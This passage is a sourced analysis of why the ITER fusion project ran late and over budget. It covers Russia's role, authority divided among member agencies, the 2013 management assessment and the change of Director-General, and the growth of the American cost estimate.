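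Russia's membership has been a harder test. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union shut it out of the Horizon Europe and Euratom research programs (Andersen, *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare*, 2026). EUROfusion, Europe's fusion research consortium, applied sanctions to Russian organizations. Yet in November 2022 Russia shipped one of ITER's ring-shaped magnets, and three years later delivered a vacuum tank used to test equipment (ITER Organization, *Port plug test facility will operate in 2026*, 2025). In June 2026 Barabaschi signed a research agreement with Russia's Kurchatov Institute in Saint Petersburg, and in July Russia's science minister toured the ITER site in France.

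Anatoly Krasilnikov, head of Russia's domestic agency, said in December 2022 that ITER's members cannot expel one another and that a member that leaves still owes its share, so leaving would be "silly" (TASS's *Nobody can expel Russia from ITER, expert clarifies*).

Krasilnikov's reasons come from the treaty and would apply to a cash contributor too. In-kind supply also makes the project depend on Russian parts. In December 2026 Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy director-general for science, said the project would stop if the expected Russian deliveries did not arrive, according to Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026). Bécoulet was speaking at a congress in Saint Petersburg and had reason to flatter his hosts, but a critic of Russia's role has made much the same point. *Russia's involvement in ITER* (Teodorescu Måwe, 2025), a question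 to the European Commission from a member of the European Parliament, called Russia's membership deeply problematic and said that excluding one party would endanger the whole project.

Others consider this an excuse. The EU exempts some international research from its nuclear sanctions, and European Pravda's *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026) argues that it could choose not to. It cites CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which ended its cooperation with Russia. The article warns that ITER gives Russia access to technology with possible military uses, though it concedes that CERN and ITER have different legal rules. Russia was only an observer at CERN, but it is a full member of ITER and is responsible for building part of the reactor. Europe could end most of its other scientific ties with Russia without leaving a reactor unfinished. The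 contrast with CERN therefore fits the lock-in argument, but it also shows that governments can end scientific cooperation when they are willing to accept the consequences.

*The Russian exception* (Euronews, 2026) reported that by September 2026 European officials were describing the same dependence as a problem. The European Court of Auditors had already warned in 2022 that Russia's involvement risked further delays and higher costs, according to Science|Business. Lock-in keeps a member in the project even if it performs badly or the others no longer want it there. During the design phase, ITER had a guideline for dealing with a party's inadequate performance, but when Russia fell behind in the 1990s, the others could only work around the problem.

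ITER is more locked in to its suppliers for some parts than for others. Bécoulet's statement that nobody else supplies what Russia supplies is true of the 54 domes, one for each section of the divertor, the component that takes the most intense heat from the plasma. But Japan also makes gyrotrons, and four other members contribute to the blanket that lines the vessel, so replacing Russia's share of those would be slow and expensive but possible. Using several suppliers costs more in tooling and testing but makes the project less dependent on any one government.

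## The view that divided authority caused the delays

In-kind supply helps keep members in ITER because each controls parts that the others need. According to one account of the delays, that control also let any member hold up the others. The two main proponents of this account held the project's highest offices. Robert Iotti chaired the ITER Council in 2014, and Bernard Bigot became Director-General in March 2015.

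### Iotti's and Bigot's diagnosis

Iotti told Congress in July 2014 that the treaty was one of the project's most difficult problems, perhaps the most difficult. The Director-General is responsible for the whole machine but has no direct control over the domestic agencies, which hold the money. Iotti said that very often the ITER Organization considered a design change essential but the agency responsible for the part lacked the funds. The decision then needed the members' agreement, and any one member could block it.

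Bigot reached much the same conclusion in Nature in 2015, writing that ITER's main problem had been the lack of a clearly defined authority over the entire project. Authority was also divided within the central organization, where each member had a deputy director-general who ran a large department and officially represented that member. Bigot accepted that sharing out the work had trained specialists and developed industries, but thought the disadvantages had come to outweigh these benefits.

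Europe's agency, Fusion for Energy, had the opposite complaint. Its *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union* (2015) objected that the ITER Organization specified every part but was not responsible for the budget that paid for it. Until shortly before the report, no adequate mechanism had required the organization to compensate an agency for a costly change. The European Commission's *The ITER Project Status* (2017) agreed that the organization was largely responsible for the design changes but did not directly bear their cost. Divided authority could therefore do damage both when an agency refused a worthwhile change and when the ITER Organization insisted on one that was not worth making.

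All of these witnesses had something to gain from blaming divided authority. Iotti found it easier to blame a treaty he considered virtually impossible to change than the Council he chaired. Bigot had made full authority over the project a condition of taking the job, and Fusion for Energy had large cost overruns to explain. But Fusion for Energy and the central organization were on opposite sides of these disputes, so their agreement about the cause carries some weight. Iotti also listed other causes, such as the jump in commodity prices between 2005 and 2010, the novelty of the machine and the unfinished state of some designs.

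### A design change that nobody will pay for

Suppose the ITER Organization wants to change the shape of a component. Agency A, which makes it, would spend an extra €15 million. Agencies B, C and D could simplify the parts around it and save a total of €40 million. The project would save €25 million overall, so a single owner would approve the change.

The table shows what each member would gain or lose under three arrangements. The figures are invented, and none of the four agencies is Europe's.

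| | Nobody compensates A | B, C and D compensate A | A central fund compensates A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | loses €15 million | breaks even | loses €1.4 million |
| B | gains €20 million | gains €12.5 million | gains €18.6 million |
| C | gains €12 million | gains €7.5 million | gains €10.6 million |
| D | gains €8 million | gains €5 million | gains €6.6 million |
| Europe and the other two members | no effect | no effect | lose €9.5 million |

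Without compensation, A has little reason to agree. At best it would earn extra credit, which it cannot use to pay the manufacturer, and its government approved a budget for the old design. The Director-General cannot order A to spend the money, and if the question goes to the Council, A's government can refuse there too.

In principle B, C and D could pay A's €15 million out of their savings and still be €25 million better off. But each would prefer the other two to pay, and has a reason to understate its own savings, while A has a reason to overstate its costs. A's bill also comes before the savings, which may be smaller than expected.

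With a central fund, the agencies do not have to bargain over each change separately. Because all seven members pay into it, A's loss falls to €1.4 million. Members that gain nothing from this change also have to pay, and Europe pays the most, €6.8 million. They might accept this if they expected to benefit from other changes. Before 2015, however, the Director-General had very little such money and needed the Council's approval to use any other reserves, according to Physics Today's *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed* (2015). Iotti told the magazine that disagreements over changes could lead to "interminable discussions" lasting months.

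Delay can soon cost more than the disputed change. In 2015 Nuclear Engineering International reported that each year of delay added about €200 million in running costs alone, or nearly €17 million a month. If the dispute over A's component held up the whole project, the first month of waiting would cost more than the €15 million in dispute. But if the members shared running costs in the same proportions as construction costs, A would pay only about €1.5 million a month. For almost ten months, refusing would cost A less than agreeing, and by then the delay would have cost the seven members about €165 million in total.

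The savings might also disappear while the members argued, because B, C and D would keep making parts to the old design. If this reduced the possible savings by €4 million a month, the change would no longer be worth making after a little over six months.

These monthly costs apply only if the disputed part determines when the machine will be finished. A dispute over any other part may add little expense beyond the time of the people involved. Delays can also overlap, so adding up the lengths of the disputes may overstate how late they made the project.

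### The halted foundation

The reactor building stands on a concrete slab 1.5 meters thick. In June 2013, workers stopped laying steel reinforcement in the center of the slab, where the reactor would stand, when they had just begun the first two of 16 layers. They resumed on 20 January 2014. ITER's *Work on central rebar resumes* (2014) attributes the interruption to the difficulty of the design, in which circular and right-angled patterns of steel bars had to meet, and says that all parties then accepted a new version. Science (2014) attributes the interruption to disputes over the design.

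Khatchadourian (2014), in *A Star in a Bottle*, describes one such dispute. To save money, Europe's agency had insisted on a slab half as thick as the design specified, and the French nuclear regulator decided this was unsafe. ITER's engineers designed a new structure to spread the machine's weight more widely. Stefano Chiocchio, the head of design integration, then took six months to find space for it among components that were already designed.

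Chiocchio spoke in about late August 2013, so at least half of those six months came before the halt. All six may have, since ITER's *Foundations* says that the central organization and Europe's agency had finalized the slab's design in February. The argument over thickness probably contributed to the halt, but the reinforcement seems to have needed more work after the two sides thought they had finished.

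The halt affected only part of the slab. Workers poured the first concrete in one corner on 11 December 2013, while work on the center was still halted, according to ITER's *Warm concrete in the chilly dawn* (2014). They completed the slab in August 2014, so the halt could have delayed it by at most about eight months.

Divided authority was partly to blame. Europe's agency stood to keep the saving from a cheaper concrete slab, while the ITER Organization had to do much of the redesign of what stood on it. A single owner might also have wanted a cheaper slab, and would have faced the same regulator, but it would have had to weigh the saving against the cost of the redesign.

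### The building that waited for data

Dividing the work caused more problems on the floors above. Europe's agency could not finish designing the building until the ITER Organization told it what the building would contain, and the organization needed that information from the other agencies. Rem Haange, ITER's technical director, told Nature in October 2012 that they had not supplied a single piece of data when he arrived in 2011. The article, republished by Scientific American as *Nuclear Fusion Project Struggles to Put the Pieces Together*, reported that designs were going back and forth between the central organization and the agencies because no single body controlled the money.

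Haange expected to finish the building's design in March 2013. To avoid a late start, Fusion for Energy had agreed to begin construction with data for only the lowest floor and to receive data for the other seven in stages. The ITER Organization missed the agreed dates and kept requesting changes. By November 2015, Fusion for Energy had final designs for three levels and had approved a fourth. Some of its work was by then up to 45 months late, and the buildings were particularly affected.

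Late changes were difficult because builders often cannot drill into a finished wall that must contain radioactive material. The designers therefore had to decide in advance where to embed more than 80,000 steel plates for attaching equipment, even though some of the equipment had no final design. Europe's agency had to pay for the plates and complained that there were too many. Chiocchio told Khatchadourian that these arguments were delaying the building and guessed that each lost day would cost close to a million euros, nearly twice what running costs alone would imply.

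The best evidence that divided authority caused the delays comes from Europe's agency, which paid for changes that others requested and depended on data from other agencies. The data came through a central organization, but neither it nor Europe's agency could instruct the agencies that supplied it. Even so, a single owner would also have lacked data if it had started building before it finished designing the machine. The European Commission also cites stricter safety requirements after the 2011 Fukushima accident, which would have forced changes on any owner.

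In June 2015 Bigot froze all changes that affected the buildings' design, and the agency finished the three levels within months. The two organizations had also just merged their building teams, so the freeze may not be the only reason. But the ITER Organization had been issuing many of the changes itself. An earlier Director-General could probably have stopped those changes without authority over the agencies, which makes part of this delay a failure of management.

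### The empty coil building

Bigot also cited the building where Europe was to make four of the ring-shaped magnets, which are too large to transport. Europe completed the building in December 2011, but in May 2015 Nuclear Engineering International found only a few boxes of conductor inside. The winding equipment had not arrived because the contracts for it were late. By November 2015 most of the tooling was in place, and the agency expected to finish fitting out the building in January 2016, about four years after its completion.

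This delay began with a failed tender. In 2009, the ITER Organization authorized Europe's agency to procure the coils. The agency received one bid, jointly from the French firm Alstom and the German firm Babcock Noell. It rejected the bid as far too expensive and, according to Nuclear Engineering International, canceled the tender in July 2012. The agency then divided the contract into seven parts, and 27 companies had shown interest by October.

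Bigot's example does not fit his diagnosis well. Europe was responsible for the building, the tooling and these four coils, so the agency could buy the equipment without another member's agreement. A central buyer might have received the same bid and rejected it too. The agency also had internal problems. The consultants Ernst & Young called its decision-making "cumbersome" in a study, according to Research Professional News' *Bad Iter management puts project at risk, warns report* (2013).

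In-kind supply may still have influenced the decision. Europe alone would have paid the higher price, whereas all seven members would have shared the cost of any delay to the project. But there is no direct evidence that the agency reasoned this way.

It is also unclear whether the idle building delayed the machine. *ITER Update* (2013) reports that ITER's scientific advisers warned in May 2013 that the coils could delay first plasma if they continued to fall behind, and gave the same warning about the buildings and the vacuum vessel. Because the reactor building was also late, magnets finished on time might have gone into storage.

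### Cable for the central magnet

A dispute between Japan and the United States fits the structural account better. The United States was building the central magnet with cable from Japan. ITER needed the cable to survive 60,000 pulses of current, but in 2010 samples from two Japanese companies were degrading after 6,000. American officials approached a New Jersey supplier, whose sample did well in 2012 tests, and urged Japan to buy from it.

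A former US official told Khatchadourian that it was very hard to persuade Japan to spend so much money in the United States. Japan refused, and its manufacturers twisted their cable more tightly. The cable passed after more than two years of trials and discussion. Osamu Motojima, then Director-General, denied that the Japanese manufacturers had ever failed.

A single buyer could have ordered the American cable once it passed its tests. But any buyer would have lost time when the first samples failed, and the alternative was not ready until 2012, so Japan's refusal can explain only the later part of the delay. The outcome also gave Japan the manufacturing experience it had joined ITER to gain.

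### Going over management's head

Agencies that disagreed with the central managers could appeal to the Council. Science reported in 2014 that agencies sometimes acted without the managers' knowledge and used their governments' delegates to put pressure on them. Iotti called the antagonism between the two sides one of the project's biggest problems. Since the Director-General depended on the Council, an agency with a sympathetic delegate had less reason to accept a decision it disliked. The practice is good evidence that the managers' authority was weak, but it does not show how much time was lost, because Science did not link it to a particular delay.

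The members also passed some disputes to the Director-General. Scientific American's *The Problems with ITER and the Fading Dream of Fusion Energy* describes a meeting at which India and other members disagreed about where a pipe should end. A compromise was technically impossible, so they passed the problem to Motojima, who had to negotiate with the Indian delegates. Bigot told Nuclear Engineering International that the members had discussed one technical question for six years without a definite answer, while the work that depended on it stood still. He did not say what the question was, so it is impossible to judge whether the delay affected the rest of the project.

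### Could the Council have voted?

Iotti told Congress that one member could block any decision involving cost or schedule. The treaty is less strict, since it allows a weighted vote on technical design changes. Under the draft voting rules, the other members could have approved the change without member A.

But the vote would not have given A the €15 million. A's government could have delayed the money, and the other members would have had no practical way to make it pay. They might also have hesitated to outvote A because they could be outvoted themselves on the next change. Harry Tuinder, then ITER's chief legal adviser, told Scientific American that letting the Director-General force members to supply parts would damage the relationships the project depended on.

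A fund would have solved more of the problem than a vote. The members could have created one earlier, since they agreed to it in 2015 without amending the treaty. Bigot thought it naive not to have set one up much sooner. A 2011 review had already warned the Council of many of the management issues raised in the 2013 assessment, according to Physics Today. Iotti said the difference after 2013 was the Council's attitude. In February 2014 the Council unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation in the assessment (ITER, 2014), so the need for agreement did not prevent the seven governments from acting once they all wanted to.

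Iotti told Congress that the Council had not acted sooner partly because the people who prepared its meetings did not bring forward the hardest issues, and because its long agendas did not show which items mattered most. As Khatchadourian explains, the agencies were understandably unwilling to give headquarters more control until they trusted it to use that control well, but headquarters could not become more effective without it.

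The members wanted to avoid paying for decisions they had not accepted, though they probably did not want paralysis. They kept that protection even after the harm it caused had become clear. The treaty let them do this but did not require them to go more than seven years without a fund to pay for changes.

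## The view that poor management caused the delays: the 2013 assessment and the change of director

Part of the delay therefore came from how ITER's leaders used the treaty rather than from its text. William Madia and two colleagues gave the fullest account of those failings in 2013, when the Council hired them to assess ITER's management. According to Physics Today, they warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control." They criticized the Director-General, the central organization and the Council itself.

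### The assessment and the leak

Article 18 of the treaty requires an independent assessment of ITER's management every two years, and Madia's was the third. He had directed two US government laboratories, Pacific Northwest and Oak Ridge. His colleagues on the assessment were Charles Shank, an emeritus professor at Berkeley, and T. J. Glauthier, a former US deputy secretary of energy, according to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014).

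The Council received the results of the 2013 assessment at its meeting on 20 and 21 November. ITER (2013) announced that the Council agreed with the findings and would review a plan of action early in 2014. At an extraordinary session on 13 February 2014, the Council approved reforms in response to every recommendation. It then allowed only a small number of senior managers and Council members to see the report. Iotti told Science that the Council feared a leak because people who did not know the treaty might conclude that the whole project was a major failure.

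The report leaked anyway, and within weeks Science had described the main findings and Khatchadourian had put the executive summary on the New Yorker's website. Michel Claessens, who was ITER's press contact when the Council received the assessment, writes in *How to Manage Such a Complex Program* (2020) that nobody has officially published the full text. Outsiders know the findings from the summary, a few people who read the whole report, and the replies of ITER's managers. Much of the supporting evidence therefore remains private.

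The restriction probably made reform harder, because Madia's team wanted the central organization's 565 employees to work differently, and most of them had no official access to the team's reasons.

The three assessors were all American, but their nationality is unlikely to explain much of what they found. All had held senior posts in the US Department of Energy or its laboratories. One of those laboratories, Oak Ridge, houses the American domestic agency for ITER, which has its own interests in any dispute with the central organization. But Madia, who led the team, left Oak Ridge in 2003, three years before the members signed the treaty. An Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011, and all seven members accepted Madia's findings.

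### Slow decisions and too many managers

The assessors thought that ITER had the habits of a research institute when it needed those of a construction project. In a passage that Claessens quotes, they called its culture "more academic and research oriented" and wrote that this had often led to long debates. Good ideas went unheard, and nobody took ownership of important decisions. Researchers can leave a question open until they have enough evidence, but a manufacturer waiting for a specification needs an answer by a certain date. A slightly worse design delivered on time may cost less than the best design a year late.

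Decisions also had to pass through too many people. Frank Rusco of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had read the assessment and described it at a hearing in July 2014. He called the organization top-heavy and said that managers did not leave decisions to the lowest reasonable level (House Committee on Science, Space and Technology, *Fusion*, 2014). He thought this was a bigger problem than the staff's different languages and cultures.

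Rusco also said that ITER lacked a culture of systems engineering. Systems engineers track how a machine's parts affect one another, and decide who must change what when two parts do not fit. Most of ITER's parts came from agencies that the central organization did not control, so fitting them together was its main job. Weak systems engineering would have delayed the machine even if every agency had cooperated.

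ITER had too many managers partly for political reasons. According to Science, the nationalities of the senior managers, and of the staff as a whole, had to reflect the members' shares of the funding. A management team needs at least eleven people to match the shares of the construction cost exactly. In a smaller team, at least one government has less than its share and therefore a reason to object. The assessors identified one level of management that ITER could remove. Iotti told the magazine that "inefficiencies were built in with the full consent of the parties."

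Osamu Motojima, the Director-General, told Physics Today that he had sometimes been unable to give key posts to the most qualified people regardless of nationality. Iotti replied that Motojima had always been free to do so but had not always been willing to resist political pressure. Both claims have some merit. The Council had the final say on senior appointments, so Motojima could propose the best candidate but not guarantee the appointment. He could have proposed that candidate anyway and made the governments refuse openly, at some risk to his relations with them. Bigot later told Physics Today that he would choose people on merit and that only his two deputies would need the Council's approval. The members could evidently relax the quotas without amending the treaty, but a Director-General needed their consent to do so.

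The Council was slow too. The assessors found that politics often swayed its votes and that it acted only when all seven members agreed, with a devastating effect on cost and schedule. Iotti told Congress that its meetings used to last for days without concluding anything. Yet the Council could make large technical decisions. At the November meeting where it received the assessment, it approved a tungsten divertor for the start of operations, instead of a carbon-fiber one that ITER would later have had to replace. It also added a set of magnetic coils inside the vacuum vessel to the project's baseline. The divertor decision followed more than two years of research and saved money, which must have made agreement easier, whereas changes that left one member with a large bill were much harder to agree on.

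### A schedule that few people believed

Poor planning may have done more damage than any single slow decision. In December 2013, Motojima told an audience in Washington that ITER had reached only about 52% of the reference milestones planned for the year to August (*Status Report of the ITER Project*, 2013). For the most critical parts, he said, it had reached 92% of the forecast milestones up to June.

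The two figures cover different sets of milestones and also seem to measure different things. A reference milestone keeps its original date, while managers can revise a forecast. Iotti told Congress that ITER would simply reschedule the milestones it missed. A project that does this can meet most of its forecasts and still fall further behind every year.

Motojima acknowledged that the reactor building and neighboring buildings were 23 months late and that the reference schedule did not reflect the delay. ITER's official date for first plasma was still 2020. "We don't have a realistic, believable, very high quality schedule," Iotti told Science two months later.

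The members responded by making their own plans. GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2014) reports that American officials told the auditors 2020 was unrealistic. They had the US project office assume 2023, allowing for a slip to 2024, and did not tie American deliveries to ITER's schedule. In early 2014 they expected to deliver the last American parts in 2030, three years after the official start date for deuterium-tritium operation. This was partly because the US government planned to limit its spending on ITER to $225 million a year.

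Bad schedules can cause delays as well as conceal them. If each agency works from its own guess about the schedule, the central organization cannot tell which late part will hold up the machine. An agency might pay a manufacturer to hurry a component that will then sit in storage, while nobody hurries the one holding up the machine. A bad schedule can also lead members to hold back money. Iotti said that the United States was keeping its yearly funding low until it had a schedule it could trust, and warned that this could delay ITER and raise the cost to American taxpayers.

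To regain some credibility, ITER began with a plan for 2014 alone, which its planners built from the agencies' detailed schedules and matched to the available money and staff. Iotti reported that the project met virtually all of its milestones in the first five months, but conceded that five months did not make a trend. People also meet more milestones when they set easier or more realistic ones, even if they work no faster. The better record shows that ITER had learned to predict a few months of work. Some of Europe's work was still years late in November 2015.

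### The recommendations

Madia's team made eleven recommendations. Together, the accounts by Motojima, Iotti, Science, Physics Today and Fusion Power Associates identify nine of them, if the demand that the Council behave like a board of directors counts as one. The table groups these nine by who had to act on them.

| Who had to act | Recommendation | Response by the end of 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Bring in a new Director-General sooner | A search committee began work in July and the Council chose Bigot |
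| Council | Act like a board of directors | The Council approved routine items in one package, leaving time for the difficult ones |
| Director-General | Create a project culture | An outside advisory board met for the first time in October |
| Director-General | Instill a nuclear safety culture | The same board took this on |
| Director-General | Have fewer senior managers and delegate more | A cut of about 25%, with the Council considering 50% |
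| Director-General | Strengthen systems engineering | Two chief engineers and more systems engineers |
| Director-General | Produce a realistic schedule | A plan for 2014, with a full schedule promised for June 2015 |
| Director-General | Simplify the bureaucracy | Simpler approval procedures planned, and computer-aided design brought in-house |
| Director-General and agencies | Align the interests of the central organization and the agencies | A joint working group and a new procedure for shared decisions |

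The assessors used "project culture" to mean a shared determination to get the machine built. According to Fusion Power Associates, they wanted people to feel "a sense of excitement" at every meeting. They also wanted the Council to find leaders with experience of large projects, and suggested that consultants from industry devise ways to measure whether the culture was improving.

ITER needs a French nuclear license, so it needs a nuclear safety culture in which staff are willing to report a safety problem and stop work on it even when the schedule is tight. This could conflict with the demand for urgency, at least in the short term, but a safety fault found late is likely to cause a much longer delay.

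The advisory board was an odd answer to complaints about an academic culture, because its five members all came from fusion research, according to ITER (2014). It was to advise on project and safety culture and check how ITER had carried out the reforms. Its chair, Jean Jacquinot, was also scientific adviser to Bigot, who then headed France's atomic energy commission and would soon run ITER. The members knew the subject well, but they did not come from industry and were not very distant from the people they would be judging.

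The recommendation on the agencies came closest to addressing the problem of divided authority. The joint working group devised a procedure in which staff would set out the options for a disputed decision, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. Senior people from the central organization and all seven agencies would then choose one with the Director-General, who would announce it. If they could not agree, the Council would receive the same list of options. Iotti admitted that any member could still block a decision there. The procedure gave the agencies a reason to accept decisions they had helped to make, but it gave the Director-General no control over their money.

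### Motojima's side

Motojima accepted every recommendation. He told Physics Today that controlling costs had been one of his main priorities since he arrived in 2010 and that he was pushing through dramatic changes. He announced in his Washington talk that he would cut the number of directorates by 30% and had begun to bring construction management under one department. He had already abolished the organization's bureau of international cooperation.

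Motojima also reported some progress. The French government had authorized ITER's construction in November 2012, and the agencies had signed arrangements for more than four-fifths of the in-kind work by value. The reactor building, the vacuum vessel and the main magnets had not been delayed further for half a year. But he admitted that ITER was not reducing the number of late milestones, and he asked the Council for more authority and flexibility to carry out the reforms.

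Iotti told Science that the assessment could be read as an indictment of Motojima, but that some of the obstacles the Director-General faced were outside his control. The agencies' budgets were the clearest example.

Motojima's way of running his own staff is harder to defend. People who had worked closely with ITER officials told Science that he insisted on consensus and met every day with a small group of Japanese staff, outside the normal management structure. These sources were anonymous and Motojima declined to comment, so the account may be unfair. If it is accurate, other managers could not be sure where decisions were being made, and anyone who disagreed could hold up a decision. He had good reason to seek agreement from the seven governments, which he could not command, but he did not need consensus among his staff because the treaty gave him direct authority over them.

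The Council endorsed the director's new organization only temporarily, because it was not convinced that this was the final answer, and asked for more justification. Staff therefore had to work in a structure that might soon change again, under a director whom the Council had begun looking to replace.

Iotti was not a neutral judge, because he had advised the Council throughout the period that Madia's team criticized. He had chaired its Management Advisory Committee in ITER's early years and remained on it as the American member until the end of 2013. However, he accepted the criticism of the Council, which makes his criticism of Motojima more credible.

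### Why the Council acted this time

ITER's leaders had heard many of these criticisms before. In 2007 GAO reported that the central organization faced management challenges that could significantly raise American costs. Science described both of the earlier assessments required by the treaty as critical, though much milder than Madia's. In April 2013 Ernst & Young's study reached similar conclusions about Europe's agency. According to Research Professional News, the study said the agency had not been "fit for operation" when it became independent in 2007.

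Iotti credited the Council's new attitude, saying that Madia's team had told Council members to start acting like the board of directors they were, and that this time they took the advice seriously. This does not fully explain why their attitude changed. A new chair cannot be the whole reason, because Iotti became chair only in January 2014, after the Council had accepted the findings under his Japanese predecessor, Hideyuki Takatsu.

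The leak came too late to have caused the decision. The Council approved the reforms on 13 February, when it still hoped to keep the report private. But publicity may have made it harder to let the reforms lapse. The anthropologist Catherine Alexander interviewed current and former employees between 2020 and 2022. In *Suspending failure* (2022), she reports that staff saw the assessment and the New Yorker article together as the turning point that brought in a new director. They may remember the article as more important than it was, since the assessors had already recommended a faster change of director.

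The project had also changed since 2011. At the time of the Indian review, the baseline was only about a year old and the Council was still committed to a first plasma in 2019, so the members could believe that better work would make up the lost time. By late 2013, ITER was missing about half of its milestones, the central building was almost two years late, and the first large components were about to arrive at a site that was not ready. ITER's leaders also feared that further delay would lose them funding, above all from the United States, where senators were threatening to withdraw. No document shows which of these reasons persuaded the members, but the visible failure of the 2010 schedule and the fear of losing money both fit the timing better than the leak.

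### From Ikeda to Bigot

The Council had changed directors once before. Kaname Ikeda left in July 2010, the same month the Council approved the first full baseline, and Motojima took over in what Science later called a "management reboot." The timing suggests that the Council wanted a fresh start for the construction phase. Three years later, Madia's team called ITER's leadership weak and lacking in urgency.

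Two successive directors had trouble under the same treaty, which could mean that the job was close to impossible. But Japan chose both men, under a privilege it had received when it lost the contest for the site. The members had limited the search for the project's most important post to one country's candidates, and if either man was unsuited to the job, that agreement was partly to blame.

The Council agreed to consider candidates from any member for the third director. A working group under Iotti set out the steps for the selection, and a search committee first met in Paris on 15 July 2014. Iotti said it made little sense to discuss ending Motojima's term early until they had found a successor.

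Late that year the Council chose Bernard Bigot, who was 64 and ran an organization of more than 16,000 people that is responsible for maintaining France's nuclear deterrent, among other things. He had held senior posts in government, academia and industry, according to Science's *ITER fusion project names French nuclear official as new chief*. His experience was close to what the assessors had asked for. But he already had ties to ITER, since he had supported France's bid to host it and had represented France in its dealings with ITER since 2008.

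*Science* expected Bigot to start in June 2015, when Motojima's term ended, but he took over on 5 March. The Council took more than 15 months after receiving the assessment to install a new director, and the accelerated transition shortened Motojima's term by only three or four months.

The director of Europe's agency resigned in November 2014, and Pietro Barabaschi became acting director on 1 March 2015, four days before Bigot started, according to Fusion for Energy. Both men then drew up action plans. Because ITER's central organization and its largest supplier got new leaders within the same week, it is difficult to credit any later improvement to one of them alone.

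### How much of the blame belongs to the treaty

None of the nine known recommendations required the members to amend the treaty, but this is only weak evidence that the treaty was sound. The assessors' task was to assess management, and advice to rewrite a treaty that seven governments had ratified would have been easy to ignore. The working group on the agencies had explicit instructions to find improvements that left the treaty alone. The assessment is still good evidence that ITER was badly managed.

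The people in charge were clearly responsible for some of the faults. The treaty did not require ITER to keep a schedule that ignored a 23-month delay, or prevent the Director-General from hiring systems engineers or delegating decisions. The Council could have approved many changes by a vote. The quotas were a political choice by the members, who could relax them when they wanted. But any director would have faced some of the problems, because the agencies had the money and answered to their own governments.

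People who emphasized either poor management or ITER's intergovernmental structure usually conceded that the other also contributed. The 2014 editorial *Iterative processes* attributed ITER's troubles to leadership and project management, and accused its managers of keeping information from the agencies and sticking to impossible dates. But it also criticized the agencies' absolute control over their parts of the machine. At the House hearing, Rusco listed management's faults, and Iotti immediately added that ITER had reversed the normal relationship between an owner and its contractors, because the contractors held the funds. Patricia Dehmer, who oversaw the American contribution at the Department of Energy, told the same hearing that the United States would modify the ITER agreement if it could start again.

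The case against management is stronger for the schedule and for decisions inside the headquarters, where Motojima had the authority he needed, than for the disputes with the agencies. More than five years after he left, many of the staff who spoke to Alexander still partly blamed ITER's fragmented, hierarchical system for its delays.

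## The view that any organization would have been late

A project as large and new as ITER might have run late under any treaty or director. Its members agreed to build it before engineers had finished the design. Many of its parts were the first of their kind, commodity prices rose, the French nuclear regulator had to approve the machine, and governments did not always provide the money they had planned. A single owner would have faced most of these problems too.

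### An unfinished design

When the United States signed the treaty in 2006, its officials understood that the design was 80 to 90% complete. They told GAO that they later learned it was only about 40% complete. In 2007 an international review identified extensive changes, and the ITER Organization took much longer than planned to tell the United States what the American parts had to do. By February 2014, the designs of those parts were about 52% complete.

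An estimate made from an unfinished design leaves out costs that nobody has discovered yet. The estimators also had no earlier prices for parts that no factory had ever made. The jump in commodity prices that Iotti described made the estimates worse, but it explains little of the delay. Any owner building at Cadarache would also have needed approval from the French regulator, which later stopped the reactor's assembly.

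The unfinished design is the best reason to think ITER would have been late under any organization. But the in-kind arrangement probably made the design harder to correct. The members had already used the 2001 version to value the work and divide it among themselves, so a later change could mean renegotiating with one or more agencies. A single owner would have had to change only its own plans and contracts.

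### Why the American estimate more than tripled

In 2013 five senators asked GAO to find out why the American contribution had become so expensive. One was Dianne Feinstein of California, who chaired the subcommittee that writes the Department of Energy's budget, according to *Report Reviews Challenges to US ITER Program* (AIP's FYI, 2014). Over the following year, GAO's auditors studied the department's documents, compared its estimates with GAO's standards for reliable estimates, and interviewed ten specialists in fusion and project management, including Iotti.

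In 2005 the department expected to spend $1.122 billion and finish in 2013. In 2008 it raised its cost estimate to between $1.45 billion and $2.2 billion and moved completion to 2017. By August 2013 the estimate was $3.915 billion, with completion in 2033.

Officials explained the 2008 increase by better-developed designs, exchange rates and commodity prices, the 2007 design review, and new allowances for risk, but GAO's report gives no amounts for these. It does give amounts for the later increase, measured from the top of the 2008 range:

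| Reason for the increase after 2008 | Change |
|---|---|
| Better knowledge of what the parts would cost | +$770 million |
| Delays to the international project and slow American funding | +$544 million |
| Larger cash contributions to the ITER Organization | +$348 million |
| Extra parts the United States agreed to supply | +$39 million |
| More contingency, money set aside for problems | +$681 million |
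| A 2008 allowance for poorly understood risks, since removed | −$667 million |
| Total | +$1,715 million |

The last two changes almost cancel out, so the allowances for risk explain very little of the increase. Better knowledge of the parts accounts for about 45% of it, and any owner would probably have discovered most of those costs. The larger cash contributions are harder to call unavoidable, because they paid for growth in the ITER Organization's own budget, some of it approved and some only expected. The $544 million for delays covers both late specifications from France and tight budgets in Washington, and GAO did not separate the two.

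The auditors also found some direct evidence that dividing the work cost money. By February 2014 the United States had saved about $120 million, only about 3% of its cost estimate, by partly reversing the division and letting one buyer purchase common items for several members. For example, the ITER Organization bought piping for the American cooling and vacuum systems, and Europe bought the cable trays.

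These explanations came from the department, which had its own record to defend. GAO judged the department's cost estimate only partly credible, because nobody outside the project had made an independent estimate and the project office had not tested how the total would change if its figure for the cooling water system, the most expensive American part, was wrong.

### The $6.5 billion review

Another group of reviewers, from the department's Office of Science, examined the same estimate in August 2013 and concluded that the American contribution was more likely to cost between $4 billion and $6.5 billion. According to Physics Today's *US taking a hard look at its involvement in ITER* (2014), they reached the higher figure by adding $1.5 billion to the project office's $3.1 billion for hardware and increasing the cash contribution from $0.8 billion to $1.9 billion. Most of the added hardware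 cost came from raising the contingency on unfinished work from 47% to 130%.

The reviewers thought the project office had underestimated how hard it would be to get French approval for ITER's earthquake resistance, safety and handling of tritium. They also worried that the design of the whole machine was only 55% complete and that Cadarache had too few experienced project managers to combine parts from so many countries. Only the concern about managers was about how the members had organized the project.

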